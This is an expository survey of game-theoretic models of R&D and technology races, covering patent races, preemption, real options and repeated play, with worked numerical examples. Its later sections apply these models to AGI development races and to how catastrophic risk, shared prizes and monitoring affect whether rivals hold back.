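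The follower has about a one-in-three chance of completing its first stage before the leader finishes. If it does, it has an even chance of winning, so overall it wins about 17 percent of the time.

The model gives a less definite prediction of what happens when one firm first takes the lead. Grossman and Shapiro identify two effects on the leader. Being closer to the prize encourages it to speed up, which they call the pure progress effect. In the example, a firm working alone would spend 1.8 a year on the first stage and 3.2 on the second. But the follower may slow down or leave, which lets the leader ease off, an effect they call diminished rivalry.

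The second effect can dominate. Suppose that in the example, a patent on the result of the first stage forced the follower out of the race. Each firm would spend 5.2 a year at the start, and the winner of the first stage would then cut its spending to 3.2 a year. At the start, the race would be worth 18.7 to each firm, compared with 18.0 without the patent. Ending the contest early would reduce spending in the second stage, but the firms would lose most of that saving by spending more to win the first.

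In Grossman and Shapiro's simulations, followers were most likely to quit when the prize was small, the fixed cost or discount rate was high, or the cost of extra speed rose steeply. Those that stayed usually slowed down, and none sped up. But a follower can speed up in principle. In one example Grossman and Shapiro constructed, both firms work slowly until one completes the first stage, and then both work fast, even though each would prefer to go slowly throughout if its rival did the same.

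They also asked whether a leader would ever sell its intermediate result to the follower. Sharing saves the follower from repeating the work and gives the project a second laboratory for the final stage, but it also starts the most expensive part of the contest. In the example, the firms' combined value is 58.6 when one leads and 60.8 when both are in the final stage, so they could agree on a price. With no discounting, the totals would be 70.3 and 66.7, and the leader would keep its result because the benefit of finishing sooner would no longer justify the extra spending.

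Harris and Vickers added chance to their earlier work in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987). They found that the leader makes a greater effort than the follower, and that effort rises as the gap between them narrows. This holds throughout their main model and under certain conditions in a second one. Vickers's thesis includes an early, similar model that resembles a tug-of-war, in which a firm wins by getting a set number of stages ahead of its rival. Both firms spend heavily when the race is close. Once one takes the lead, both cut spending sharply but neither stops completely, and the leader will very probably win.

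When progress depends partly on chance, a follower can stay in the race instead of leaving at once, because the leader may be unlucky. But the follower spends less than the leader and tends to fall further behind, which economists call increasing dominance. This implies that most of the competition takes place while firms are level, and that both will spend comparatively little during a long period with a clear leader.

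### When followers work harder

Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, found conditions under which followers outspend leaders. He wanted to explain cases where a firm that fell behind sped up, such as Intel's response in 2000 to a rival chip that used less power. In his model, a firm's hazard rate is the sum of two parts, one that depends on its current effort and one that depends on its accumulated knowledge, which can go out of date. The race has no stages, so either firm may make the winning discovery at any time.

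A leader with a large stock of knowledge may win even if it does little new research. It can therefore cut its spending without losing much of its advantage, a result Doraszelski calls the pure knowledge effect. The follower has less knowledge, so new research is worth more to it.

To show the difference, suppose the previous example has only one stage, and the leader's past work gives it a hazard rate of 0.3 a year without further spending. Each firm can add to its hazard rate by spending, on the same terms as before. The stock of knowledge stays fixed, unlike in Doraszelski's full model.

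| What the leader's advantage consists of | Leader's yearly spending | Follower's yearly spending |
|---|---|---|
| It has completed the first of two stages | 5.5 | 1.6 |
| Its past work gives it a hazard rate of 0.3 in a one-stage race | 6.3 | 14.4 |

A success in the two-stage race only brings the follower to a tie, worth 30.4, whereas in the one-stage race it wins the full 100. The leader would also win 100, but its current position is already worth 49.7, compared with 24.0 for the follower. The follower therefore gains more from a discovery and spends more than the leader to make one. It still wins less often, about 41 percent of the time, because the leader's existing knowledge continues to raise the leader's chance of discovery.

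The one-stage example also differs from the staged models in that a lead raises total spending instead of lowering it. The two firms spend 20.7 a year between them, but would spend 19.6 if they had the same total knowledge split equally. Doraszelski finds the same pattern in his full model when the hazard rate rises in proportion to knowledge, with total spending lowest when competition is close.

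His result holds even in a version where research helps a firm only by adding to its knowledge, not by producing a discovery directly. The follower still spends more. This depends on the assumption that additional knowledge does not become more productive as a firm accumulates it. If it does, the leader has a growing reason to invest, which may initially outweigh the pure knowledge effect. The follower may then invest less than the leader until it has built up enough knowledge.

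Doraszelski could not solve the model with algebra, so he computed its equilibria for 1,458 combinations of assumptions, leaving out a few where the calculations were unreliable. In half the combinations, the hazard rate rose in proportion to knowledge, and the follower always spent more than the leader. In the other half, knowledge had increasing returns, and the follower spent more at every position in only 13 percent of cases. These patterns come from computed examples, not general proofs, although he varied the size of the prize and the effectiveness of research a hundredfold.

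The gap in knowledge may close even when the follower spends less. It closed from every starting position in 68 percent of the cases with increasing returns. One reason is that when knowledge goes out of date at a constant rate, the firm with more of it loses more.

A follower can narrow the gap and still be unlikely to win. In one of Doraszelski's examples, the leader begins with a large stock of knowledge and the follower with none. The follower outspends the leader throughout and narrows the gap, but has only a 28 percent chance of winning. The leader can ease off because it loses little by doing so.

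In both sets of models, past work gives a firm an advantage, but the models differ on whether it makes new spending more or less valuable to the firm. New spending is more valuable if past work gives the firm access to the final stage, and less valuable if past work can produce the discovery by itself. Doraszelski notes that the leader's incentive would be stronger if knowledge and current effort multiplied each other, because old knowledge would then be useless without new research. An AI developer's experience might help it use a larger training run more effectively, which would give a leader more reason to spend, or it might let the developer reach the same result with less computing power, which would let it spend less.

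### Races with no finish line

If competition continues indefinitely, a firm cares how each innovation changes its later profits and costs. In *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) asked whether the gap between two such firms tends to grow or shrink. They found that it tends to move in whichever direction raises the firms' combined payoffs.

This can happen without any cooperation. Suppose a slightly wider gap would raise the leader's payoff by 20 and lower the follower's by 10, a combined gain of 10. The leader has more to gain by widening the gap than the follower has by preventing it, so the leader works harder. If the leader would gain only 5 and the follower would lose 15, a combined loss of 10, the follower would work harder. Each firm pursues its own interest, but the leader works harder when a wider gap would raise their combined payoff, and the follower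 works harder when it would lower it.

Those payoffs depend partly on profits in the product market. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2001) gives a formula that shows how these profits can change with the technology gap between two firms. The firms sell to customers who spend a fixed amount, here 100. If customers see the products as identical, firms with equal technology earn no profit, while a firm that is far ahead can keep almost 100. If customers see the products as partial substitutes, equal firms may earn about 33 each, and their combined profit rises from about 67 to almost 100 as one of them pulls far ahead. If the products do not compete at all, each firm earns 50 whatever its technology, so a lead brings no extra profit.

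Fierce price competition can therefore help one firm become dominant, because firms earn so little when they are level. Vickers had reached a related conclusion for a series of patent races. Intense competition in the product market can lead to increasing concentration, while milder competition can let the firms take turns as leader. So a period of low prices between evenly matched rivals may be a reason to expect less competition later.

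Costs can work in the opposite direction. If both firms expect to spend heavily when the gap is wide, a wide gap is less attractive to them jointly, and the follower has a stronger reason to prevent it. Budd and colleagues found equilibria in which this effect sustains itself, because expected spending affects how the gap moves, which in turn affects spending. The follower can then work harder than the leader even though every other influence in the model favours the leader. The profits at each gap therefore don't always predict which firm will pull ahead.

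Aghion and colleagues studied how such races affect economic growth. In their model, a follower must draw level before it can take the lead. Firms spend most when they are level, because a single innovation then lets a firm escape competition with an equal. If the gap is large and the products are close substitutes, neither firm has much immediate reason to invest. The leader already earns nearly all the available profit, and the follower would still earn almost nothing after one more step.

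Spillovers let a follower catch up without spending anything. Aghion and colleagues found that a little imitation almost always speeds up growth. Imitation makes a lead less valuable, but it also brings firms level more often, which is when they do the most research. Too much imitation slows growth, because a firm has little reason to innovate if it expects rivals to copy its work immediately. A moderate rate of copying can therefore keep competitors close together and their spending high.

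*A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner, 2004) shows that competition can be fiercest when one firm is ahead, rather than when the firms are level. In the model, a firm that is far enough ahead may invest to make its lead permanent. A firm that is behind may invest to regain the lead or to prevent its rival from securing it permanently. Spending can therefore be high when there is a gap between the firms and one more innovation would make the lead durable.

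In *Two Ways to the Top*, Andrews finds that making risky, radical innovation cheaper increases a follower's effort when the gap is large but reduces it when the gap is small. Falling far behind is less damaging if a firm can later recover in one jump, so a follower has less reason to defend a position close to the leader. The possibility of a jump also makes a large lead less profitable. In *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races*, Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2008) ran endless races in the laboratory. In most of these races, one player tended to become entrenched as leader, although investment was highest when the players were close.

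## When to commit: waiting for information or moving first

A firm entering a race has to decide when to commit money it cannot get back. If it waits, it may learn that the prize is not worth having, but a rival may take the prize first.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose a new market will turn out to be worth either 150 or nothing, with equal probability, and everyone will know which after one period. Entry costs 30. A firm with no rival expects a profit of 75 − 30 = 45 if it enters now. If it waits, it pays the 30 only when the market turns out to be valuable, so it expects (150 − 30) / 2 = 60. Waiting is worth 15 more because half the time it saves the firm 30.

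Economists call the right to invest later a real option. Like a financial option, it lets the holder invest after good news and decline to after bad news. In this example, the option's value comes entirely from uncertainty, so the firm would gain nothing by waiting if the market were certain to be worth 75.

Now suppose there are two firms. A firm that enters alone in the first period takes the whole market, and firms that enter together split it. The table shows what one firm expects to make.

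| | Rival enters now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm enters now | 7.5 | 45 |
| Firm waits | 0 | 22.5 |

Entering now is better for each firm whatever its rival does. Both therefore enter and make 7.5 each, although they would make 22.5 each if both waited.

A higher entry cost affects how many firms enter, but it does not make them more patient. At any cost below 75, a firm whose rival waits earns twice as much by entering now as by waiting too. At a cost of 40, two firms that entered now would each lose 2.5 on average, while one alone would make 35, so one enters and the other stays out, though the model does not predict which. If the firms cannot coordinate and both follow the same strategy, each enters now with probability 7/8, and both enter about three times in four.

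The rush depends on latecomers getting little or nothing. If entry again cost 30, but a firm could enter after the news and still win 30 percent of the market from a firm already there, the early firm would expect to make 22.5, the same as if both waited, and the latecomer would expect 7.5, the same as if both entered now. If latecomers could win more than 30 percent, waiting would be better whatever the rival did.

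### Moving earlier to avoid being second

With more than two dates to choose from, each firm can try to move just before the other. Fudenberg and Tirole studied this in a model where two firms decide when to adopt a new technology that gets cheaper over time.

Suppose a machine costs 200 today and its price falls at a rate of 10 percent a year. It earns 15 a year for a firm that is the only one to have it, and 6 a year for each firm if both do. The discount rate is 5 percent. With these invented numbers, the second firm to buy does best by waiting until year 16. The first would ideally buy in year 7, which would have a present value of 61 for it and 36 for its rival. But the rival would rather buy slightly before year 7 than come second, and the first firm would then rather buy slightly before that. The same reasoning moves the purchase forward to about 15 months from now, when the machine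 still costs 176 and buying first is worth no more than buying second. One firm buys then, and both end up with 36, so competition to buy first has removed the whole advantage of doing so.

Fudenberg and Tirole found that preemption always equalizes payoffs in this way between two firms, but not necessarily among more. Their argument assumes that firms can act at any instant, so they had to define strategies in an unusual way. Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, checked the result by letting firms move only on fixed dates. As the gaps between the dates shrink, the only equilibrium in which both firms use the same strategy approaches the one that Fudenberg and Tirole described.

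But preemption is not inevitable. Suppose that in the machine example each firm already earns 5 a year, and will lose this income if its rival buys first. If both wait until year 34 and then buy together, each firm's payoff is worth 102 today. Buying earlier would be worth at most 96, so neither has a reason to do it. Preempting each other is still an equilibrium, and would leave each with 42. As Steg explains, late joint adoption is possible when it pays at least as much as leading at any earlier date. Firms with profitable existing businesses may therefore be able to put off a costly change for a long time if each expects the other to do the same.

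### When rivals wait longer than a lone firm would

*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 1999) added uncertainty to the timing decision. Two firms can compete for a patent whose value fluctuates randomly. Starting research costs 1, continuing it costs 0.4 a year, and each active firm's hazard rate of discovery is 0.2 a year. The discount rate is 5 percent. The table shows how valuable the patent must become before research begins.

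| | Patent value varies by 15% a year | Patent value varies by 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even for one firm, ignoring the value of waiting | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| One firm with no rival | 5.20 | 8.12 |
| Two firms that preempt each other: first to start | 3.48 | 4.11 |
| Two firms that preempt each other: second to start | 5.25 | 6.48 |
| Two firms that start together at the best time for both | 6.80 (not an equilibrium) | 10.6 |

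When uncertainty is low, having a rival removes most of the value of waiting, so the first firm starts when the patent is worth little more than the break-even level. When uncertainty is high, both firms can wait until the patent is worth 10.6, holding off longer than a firm with no rival would.

They can do this because, once the patent is fairly valuable, if one firm starts research, its rival starts at once. Each firm then pays the full cost of research for half the chance of winning, so the prize must be larger than a lone firm would need before starting is worthwhile. Weeds compares the firms to long-distance runners who stay in a pack at a moderate pace until one of them begins the final sprint.

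Waiting is fragile even at high uncertainty, because the firms could preempt each other, starting at 4.11 and 6.48, if each feared the other was about to move. Weeds argues that they would settle on waiting because both do better that way. The model also assumes that a firm sees its rival start and can respond immediately. Faster discovery makes preemption more likely, because an early start then gives the rival less time to catch up.

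Two later models make joint waiting look less like a special case. In *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments*, two firms add capacity several times in a growing market. When demand is volatile enough, the only equilibrium is for both to invest together at the date best for society. In Leung and Kwok's *Real options game models of R&D competition between asymmetric firms with spillovers*, the second firm's research also helps the first, for example through researchers exchanging ideas. In their model, this spillover always rules out preemption, and firms with similar costs usually start together, though not if discovery is fast enough.

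### When rivals cannot see each other's progress

The firms in these models can watch each other, but *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) studies two firms that improve their inventions in secret and must choose when to patent them. Progress comes in random steps, and the first firm to patent ends the race.

Each firm patents once its invention is valuable enough, and it lowers that threshold steadily over time because its rival becomes more likely to patent first. At the start, a firm can be fairly sure that its rival has little to patent. Later, a rival that has not yet patented may be one small improvement away from doing so.

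If both firms could see each other's progress, they would patent sooner on average. Each would know when its rival was close and would patent first to avoid losing. The rival would expect this and move earlier still. Hopenhayn and Squintani show that, under some conditions on the payoffs, a race with visible progress is over by the time the average of the two inventions reaches the standard that secretive firms would accept only in the very long run. Secrecy slows the race, which in some cases brings the firms closer to maximizing their joint profit. *Potential competition in preemption games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2012) reaches a similar conclusion about firms that do not know whether they have a rival. Hiding a rival's existence tends to preserve some of the profit that preemption would destroy.

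The loss from early patenting is hard to measure. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2016), in *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure*, fitted a related model to American seed breeding in the late 1980s. They estimated that the best research time for society was 43 percent longer than firms took, and that the resulting seeds were worth only 62 percent of what they could have been. Weakening patents until the industry supported two firms instead of four would have recovered much of the loss. However, they could not observe how quickly a seed improves with further research, so they chose values that reproduced the research times and profits in the data. The fear of being second could therefore cause large losses, but the estimate depends on the model being right about why firms stopped their research when they did.

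### Deploying AGI at an expected loss

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* applies preemption to the deployment of AGI. Tan describes the two players as states, though they could also be companies. Deploying costs I. The system is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is safe, the players divide a prize V, with a share S going to whoever did not deploy first. If it is unsafe, both suffer a loss D. Their expected payoffs are

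first mover: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second mover: SπV − (1 − π)D.

Tan takes S to be close to zero, on the view that the first AGI would give its owner lasting military and economic dominance.

A player bears the same expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, whether it moves first or second, so this loss doesn't affect the choice. Moving first is better than moving second whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), but deployment is profitable only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). The suicide region lies between these two values, where a player would rather deploy at an expected loss than let its rival deploy.

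For example, suppose deployment costs 20, the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, a disaster costs each player 200 and the second mover gets nothing. Moving first beats moving second once the prize exceeds 25, but deployment is profitable only above 75. For the two players together, it is worthwhile only above 125. If a disaster cost each player 400 instead, the threshold for preferring to move first would stay at 25 but deployment would be profitable only above 125, so a worse disaster enlarges the region.

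However, Tan compares moving first only with moving second, not with both players waiting. The next table adds that case for a prize of 50, assuming that players who try to deploy at the same time are equally likely to be first and that nothing happens if both wait.

| | Rival deploys | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Player deploys | −30 | −20 |
| Player waits | −40 | 0 |

Each player should do what it expects its rival to do, whether that is deploying or waiting. It can therefore be an equilibrium for both to deploy or for both to wait, unlike in the market-entry example, where entering was always better. The size of the disaster matters too, because if each player lost only 50, a lone deployer would expect to gain 10, and deploying would be better whatever the rival did. A larger disaster makes it possible for both players to wait, but does not guarantee it.

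Tan argues that the race is already under way, so each player should assume its rival will accelerate. He contrasts this with a 2025 RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins. In that paper, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first.

A better argument for his conclusion is that the prize may keep growing. Suppose it rises by 10 each period and both players know this. At 85, a lone deployer expects to make 8, so both will try to deploy. At 75, waiting means entering that contest next period, which is worth −16 on average, while deploying now is worth 0. So both would deploy at 75 instead. The same reasoning applies at 65, at 55 and at 45, where the first mover expects to lose 24. As with the falling price of the machine, the players compete earlier because they expect a contest later.

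This chain breaks if waiting improves safety enough. Suppose the prize is fixed at 100, so that a lone deployer would make 20 now. If one more period of research would raise the chance of safety from 80 to 95 percent, waiting and then competing would be worth 27.5 to each player. If the chance would rise only to 90 percent, waiting would be worth 15, and both would deploy now. Tan leaves the best time to deploy for future research, so the paper does not establish which case is more likely. The best choice also depends on whether a player can slow down or stop after starting.

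### What the loser gets

The suicide region shrinks if the second mover receives part of the prize. In the example, a share of 25 percent raises the lower threshold from 25 to 50 and the upper one from 75 to 100. At 40 percent, both thresholds are 125, the level at which deployment is worthwhile for the players together, and the region disappears. The share needed to eliminate the region rises with the loss from a disaster, to 44 percent if the loss is 400, but never reaches half. Tan suggests that a windfall clause could provide this share if the winner paid its rival instead of good causes. The second mover might also get a share without any agreement if it could copy the winner's technology or serve customers the winner did not reach.

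The region also depends on the second mover suffering as much from a disaster as the first. If the second mover in the example escaped entirely, the lower threshold would rise to 75 and the region would vanish. If it suffered half the loss, the threshold would be 50. Tan makes a similar comparison with nuclear deterrence, where a state that does not attack can hope to avoid the war. So the argument applies to a disaster that would affect everyone, and much less to a faulty product that would mainly bring its maker lawsuits and lost customers.

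Players have a stronger incentive to move first if each thinks its own system is safer. Suppose a player gives its own system an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 70 percent. Keeping the rival from deploying then reduces the player's expected loss by 20, which equals the full cost of deployment. The player would rather deploy for no prize than let the rival go first. Here a worse disaster does strengthen the incentive to race, because the player is more anxious to stop a rival it considers less safe from deploying.

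Tan also considers a form of liability in which a developer hands over a deposit before deployment and loses it by deploying without an independent safety certificate. Because only the first mover pays, this cost does not cancel out. He calculates that the deposit would have to be twice the loss a disaster causes each player, or 400 in the example, to delay deployment until the prize reached 125. He accepts that nobody could post a deposit on the scale of a global catastrophe, but smaller ones would still help.

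In the calculation, however, a player loses the deposit only if its system proves unsafe, whereas under the proposed rule anyone who deploys without a certificate loses it. If a player were certain to lose the deposit, a deposit of 80 would be enough. Even with the full deposit, a player at the new threshold would still deploy at an expected loss of 40, because it would expect to lose just as much if its rival deployed.

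Tan discusses verification but does not include it in the formulas. If inspections showed that a rival was years from being able to deploy, the leader could safely take its time. If they showed that the leader was about to deploy, the follower might rush out an unsafe system first. The second case resembles what Hopenhayn and Squintani found when firms could see each other's progress. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with a shared prize, so that a player who learns it is behind has less to lose.

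He also doubts that a smaller AI disaster would serve as a warning, because raising the players' estimate of D does not change the threshold at which moving first beats moving second. But an accident might also lower their confidence that their systems are safe. If that confidence fell from 80 to 50 percent, the threshold would rise from 25 to 40, because only a safe system can deliver the prize and they would think they were less likely to get it.

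## Whether repeated play lets rivals hold back

In Tan's model, the game ends as soon as one player deploys. Before anyone deploys, AI developers choose their speed many times, so a developer can hold back as long as its rivals do and speed up if they don't.

### Retaliation and the final prize

When there is no final prize, the threat of retaliation can be strong. Suppose two firms each earn 4 a period while both hold back and 2 a period while both race. A firm that races alone earns 10 in the period before its rival reacts. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of 1 received next period, here 0.9. If both firms hold back forever, each firm's earnings are worth 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 today. A firm that races first gets 10 now and 2 a period after that, which is worth 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 28. Each firm therefore holds back if it expects the other to do the same but to respond to a single breach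 by racing forever, a strategy economists call a grim trigger. The threat is credible as long as racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

A final prize weakens the threat, because the winner no longer has to fear what its rivals do next. Suppose a firm can sprint in secret. With probability q, it wins a prize V before its rivals react. Otherwise they find out and everyone races, which is worth R to the firm. If H is its profit per period while all of them hold back, it will go on holding back only if

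H/(1 − δ) ≥ qV + (1 − q)R.

With H = 4, δ = 0.9, V = 100 and R = 20, the left side is 40 and the right side is 20 + 80q, so restraint holds only if q is at most 0.25. The next table changes the example in one way at a time.

| Change to the example | Highest q at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| The prize is 200 | 11% |
| Holding back earns 3 a period | 12.5% |
| The race that follows is worth nothing | 40% |
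| Twice as many firms share the income, so H and R both halve | 11% |
| An outsider may start the race anyway, with a 10% chance each period | 13% |
| Firms are more patient, with δ = 0.95 | 75% |

A larger prize could weaken restraint more than the second row suggests, because it would also make the race worth more. If R doubled along with V, a firm would gain nothing by holding back, even if no secret sprint could succeed.

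The size of q depends on how quickly a sprint can succeed and how soon rivals notice it. If a sprinting firm's hazard rate of winning is 0.5 a year, the probability that it has won passes 25 percent after about seven months. In the original example, rivals that take longer than that to respond cannot deter the firm from sprinting.

Restraint must also have no known end date. If everyone knew the date, nobody could punish a sprint just before it, so by backward induction the race would start immediately.

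### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination problem

Firms need the threat of retaliation only if one of them would gain by racing while the others held back. That is true in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both held back. In a coordination game, or stag hunt, each player wants to hold back if the other holds back and race if the other races, so each needs only to be confident that the other will hold back.

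Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show how the same race can be either game. In their model, exactly one of two countries will build AGI. Each chooses a baseline pace or a faster one that neglects risk. The country that builds AGI receives A and the other receives B. Their chances are equal if they choose the same pace, but a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates wins with probability x, less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

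A country that accelerates while its rival holds back therefore has an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B), at a cost of c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c and a coordination game if it is smaller. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, the gain is 20, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if c is below 20.

| | A country's payoff if c = 10 | A country's payoff if c = 30 |
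|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
| Its rival accelerates alone | 30 | 10 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

When c is 10, a country gains 10 by accelerating alone and 20 by accelerating when its rival does. When c is 30, a country loses 10 by accelerating alone, so both can hold back without any threat. Both might still race, because a country whose rival is accelerating gets 30 by accelerating too and only 10 by holding back.

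That second outcome depends on the assumption that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. If each accelerating country added its own loss of 30, a country facing an accelerating rival would get 10 by holding back and 0 by accelerating too. Neither would then race, and there would be no coordination problem. Abraham and colleagues list the assumption of equal danger among those that could change their results.

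*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, uses different payoffs. It responds to writers such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that any arms-control agreement over superintelligence would be extremely unstable, because a side that broke the agreement could gain a decisive advantage. In the essay's model, nothing changes if neither side builds superintelligence. If one does, it either wins and gains W at the other's expense, or loses control of its system and causes a disaster in which each side loses D. Building alone is then worthwhile only if the probability of disaster is below W/(W + D). If D is nine times W, the race becomes a coordination game once that probability passes 10 percent; if D equals W, the threshold is 50 percent. One reader replied that the gain from winning might equal or exceed the loss from a disaster.

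The loser's payoff does not appear in this formula because nobody loses while both sides hold back. It does matter in the RAND model, where holding back only slows the work and one country will still come second. Believing that a rival will eventually build AGI is therefore a reason to race, and the reason is stronger the worse it is to come second. This reason does not apply to someone who thinks a pause would leave everyone where they are.

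The answer also depends on whose losses a player counts. A firm that cares only about profit can lose no more than its future profits in a disaster. In the earlier example, holding back was worth 40 and the prize 100. If such a firm were sure to win by racing alone, it would race at any probability of disaster below 60 percent. A player who also counted the harm to everyone else might refuse to race at 1 percent. People who agree on the probability of disaster can therefore disagree about which game AI developers are playing.

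Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. In the example with c = 10, a prisoner's dilemma, suppose that until then a country earns 4 a round if both hold back, 2 if both accelerate, 6 if it accelerates alone and nothing if only its rival does. If each had to choose one pace for good, both would accelerate. With a grim trigger, under which a country holds back until its rival accelerates and then accelerates in every later round, both can hold back as long as AGI has less than a 50 percent chance of arriving in any round. When that chance is lower, a country that breaks the agreement is more likely to be punished before AGI arrives. But accelerating in this model affects only who builds AGI, not how soon it arrives, so the model leaves out part of the temptation to accelerate.

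### When stopping is permanent

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh remove the threat of retaliation. Two firms advance at the same fixed speed until they decide to stop, and a firm that stops can never start again. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Advancing creates a shared hazard, which depends on the more advanced firm's technology and disappears once both firms have stopped.

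In one of their examples, two firms compete for shares of a market. As a firm advances, its profit grows at a rate of 30 percent per unit of technology because its product improves. If its rival is level with it and stands still, the firm also takes customers from the rival, which adds 50 percentage points to that rate. Each firm advances one unit per unit of time, and the hazard rate starts at 0.2 and rises as they advance. The table applies their formulas to this example.

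| Stopping point | Level of technology | Hazard rate there | Probability of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best common stopping point for the two firms | 1.0 | 0.30 | 22% |
| Lower bound on where competition leads | 1.9 | 0.43 | 44% |
| Upper bound on where competition leads | 3.5 | 0.80 | 78% |

When the firms advance together, neither takes customers from the other, so each gains only the 30 percent. They would do best to stop together when the hazard rate reaches 0.3. But a firm deciding for itself counts the full 80 percent and is willing to continue until the hazard rate reaches 0.8.

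Fudenberg and Koh prove that no equilibrium goes beyond this upper bound if firms immediately see each other stop. At that point, a firm whose rival had just stopped would want to stop too. Each firm therefore knows that stopping would end the race, which it prefers to continuing. The lower bound is the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. A rival's progress can only strengthen a firm's reasons to continue, so at least one firm will reach the lower bound. In the equilibrium Fudenberg and Koh compute for these values, both firms stop at the upper bound, where disaster is more than three times as likely as at the best common stopping point.

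The race ends only because stopping removes the danger. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that persists after firms stop, at whatever level the technology has reached. A firm then stops only when its gain from advancing falls below the growth of the hazard rate divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard rate. In their example, with a discount rate of 10 percent, that ratio never exceeds 0.4, so a firm level with its rival, which gains 0.8 from advancing, would always want to go a little further. A high but steady risk would not stop the race, because the firms would bear it whether or not they stopped and would have less future profit to protect.

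### Slow news and doubts about the rival

Restraint in this model also depends on each firm learning promptly that the other has stopped. If the news arrives after a random delay, then during that time a firm that stops first loses ground to its rival and is still exposed to the danger the rival creates.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a dangerous technology that has a hazard rate of 1 per year, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster within a year. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers it at 25 percent, and the discount rate is 10 percent. Each firm's position is worth ten years of its current profit if both stop immediately, but only 1.2 years if both race until disaster strikes. Racing forever is still an equilibrium if the news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. At a hazard rate of 0.6, that threshold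 would fall to seven years, because a less dangerous race is easier to tolerate.

With faster news, every equilibrium in this example ends with both firms stopping, but each would rather stop second, so they may continue for a while in a war of attrition. The second firm to stop gains only the lead it can build before learning that the other has stopped, so faster news reduces the gain from continuing. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under some conditions on the payoffs, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay, or faster.

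In an extension of the model, each firm suspects that its rival may be irrational and never stop. Suppose the news takes two years on average in the same example. If each firm thinks there is less than about a 9 percent chance that the other is rational, neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Between about 9 and 17 percent, rational firms may stop immediately or race forever, depending on what they expect of each other. Above 17 percent, racing forever becomes steadily less likely as that chance rises. At 50 percent, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most 4 percent. Such low levels of trust can stop the race only because the example is so dangerous that racing is worth very little.

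When trust is low, faster news about whether a rival has stopped can keep both firms racing. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. If news takes more than 2.3 years on average, both can stop immediately, because waiting for confirmation would be too dangerous. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, each would rather continue until it hears that the other has stopped, so neither stops. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first is worthwhile, because a rational rival will follow soon enough.

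### When firms can change speed

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh drop the assumption that stopping is permanent. Each of two firms can choose any speed at any moment, from a complete pause to a maximum. Safety research advances at its own steady pace, which is slower than the firms' maximum speed. There is no danger until one firm's technology becomes more advanced than safety research can handle. Both firms then face a hazard, which continues even during a pause until safety research catches up. Pacing in this model means advancing exactly as fast as safety research.

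In the model, development has no direct cost, so a firm that slows down saves nothing on chips or staff. Including those savings would probably make pacing more attractive. A disaster costs a firm only its future profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be more willing to pace themselves if they also counted the losses to society.

As an invented example, suppose that at full speed a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 40 percent a year and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 30 percent. Safety research advances at half the maximum speed, and the discount rate is 15 percent. The hazard rate is constant whenever technology is above the safety threshold.

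Profits grow at 10 percent a year until disaster strikes if both firms race, and at 5 percent with no risk of disaster if both pace. Because racing adds 5 percentage points of growth, it is better for both firms at any hazard rate below 5 percent. No agreement to pace permanently can then survive, because either firm can secure at least the value of the race by racing.

At a hazard rate above 5 percent, both firms would prefer to pace, and each is willing to if the other's speed depends on its own. But a firm that expects its rival to race regardless would lose half of its 40 percent growth, or 20 percentage points, by slowing to the pace of safety research, so it would rather race unless the hazard rate is above 20 percent. Racing and pacing are therefore both equilibria between 5 and 20 percent. Above 20 percent, permanent racing is not an equilibrium, because a leader would slow down even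 if its rival did not.

| Hazard rate above the safety threshold | Value of racing, in years of current profit | Value of pacing | What the firms may do if they see each other's speed | Longest detection lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.5 | 10 | Race | None |
| 6% | 9.1 | 10 | Race or pace | 8 months |
| 10% | 6.7 | 10 | Race or pace | 3.3 years |
| 15% | 5 | 10 | Race or pace | 8.1 years |
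| 25% | 3.3 | 10 | Pace | Any |

Faster safety research lowers both limits because racing then adds less growth. If the research advanced at 80 percent of the maximum speed, the limits would fall from 5 and 20 percent to 2 and 8 percent. However, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can, if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with the distance above the threshold.

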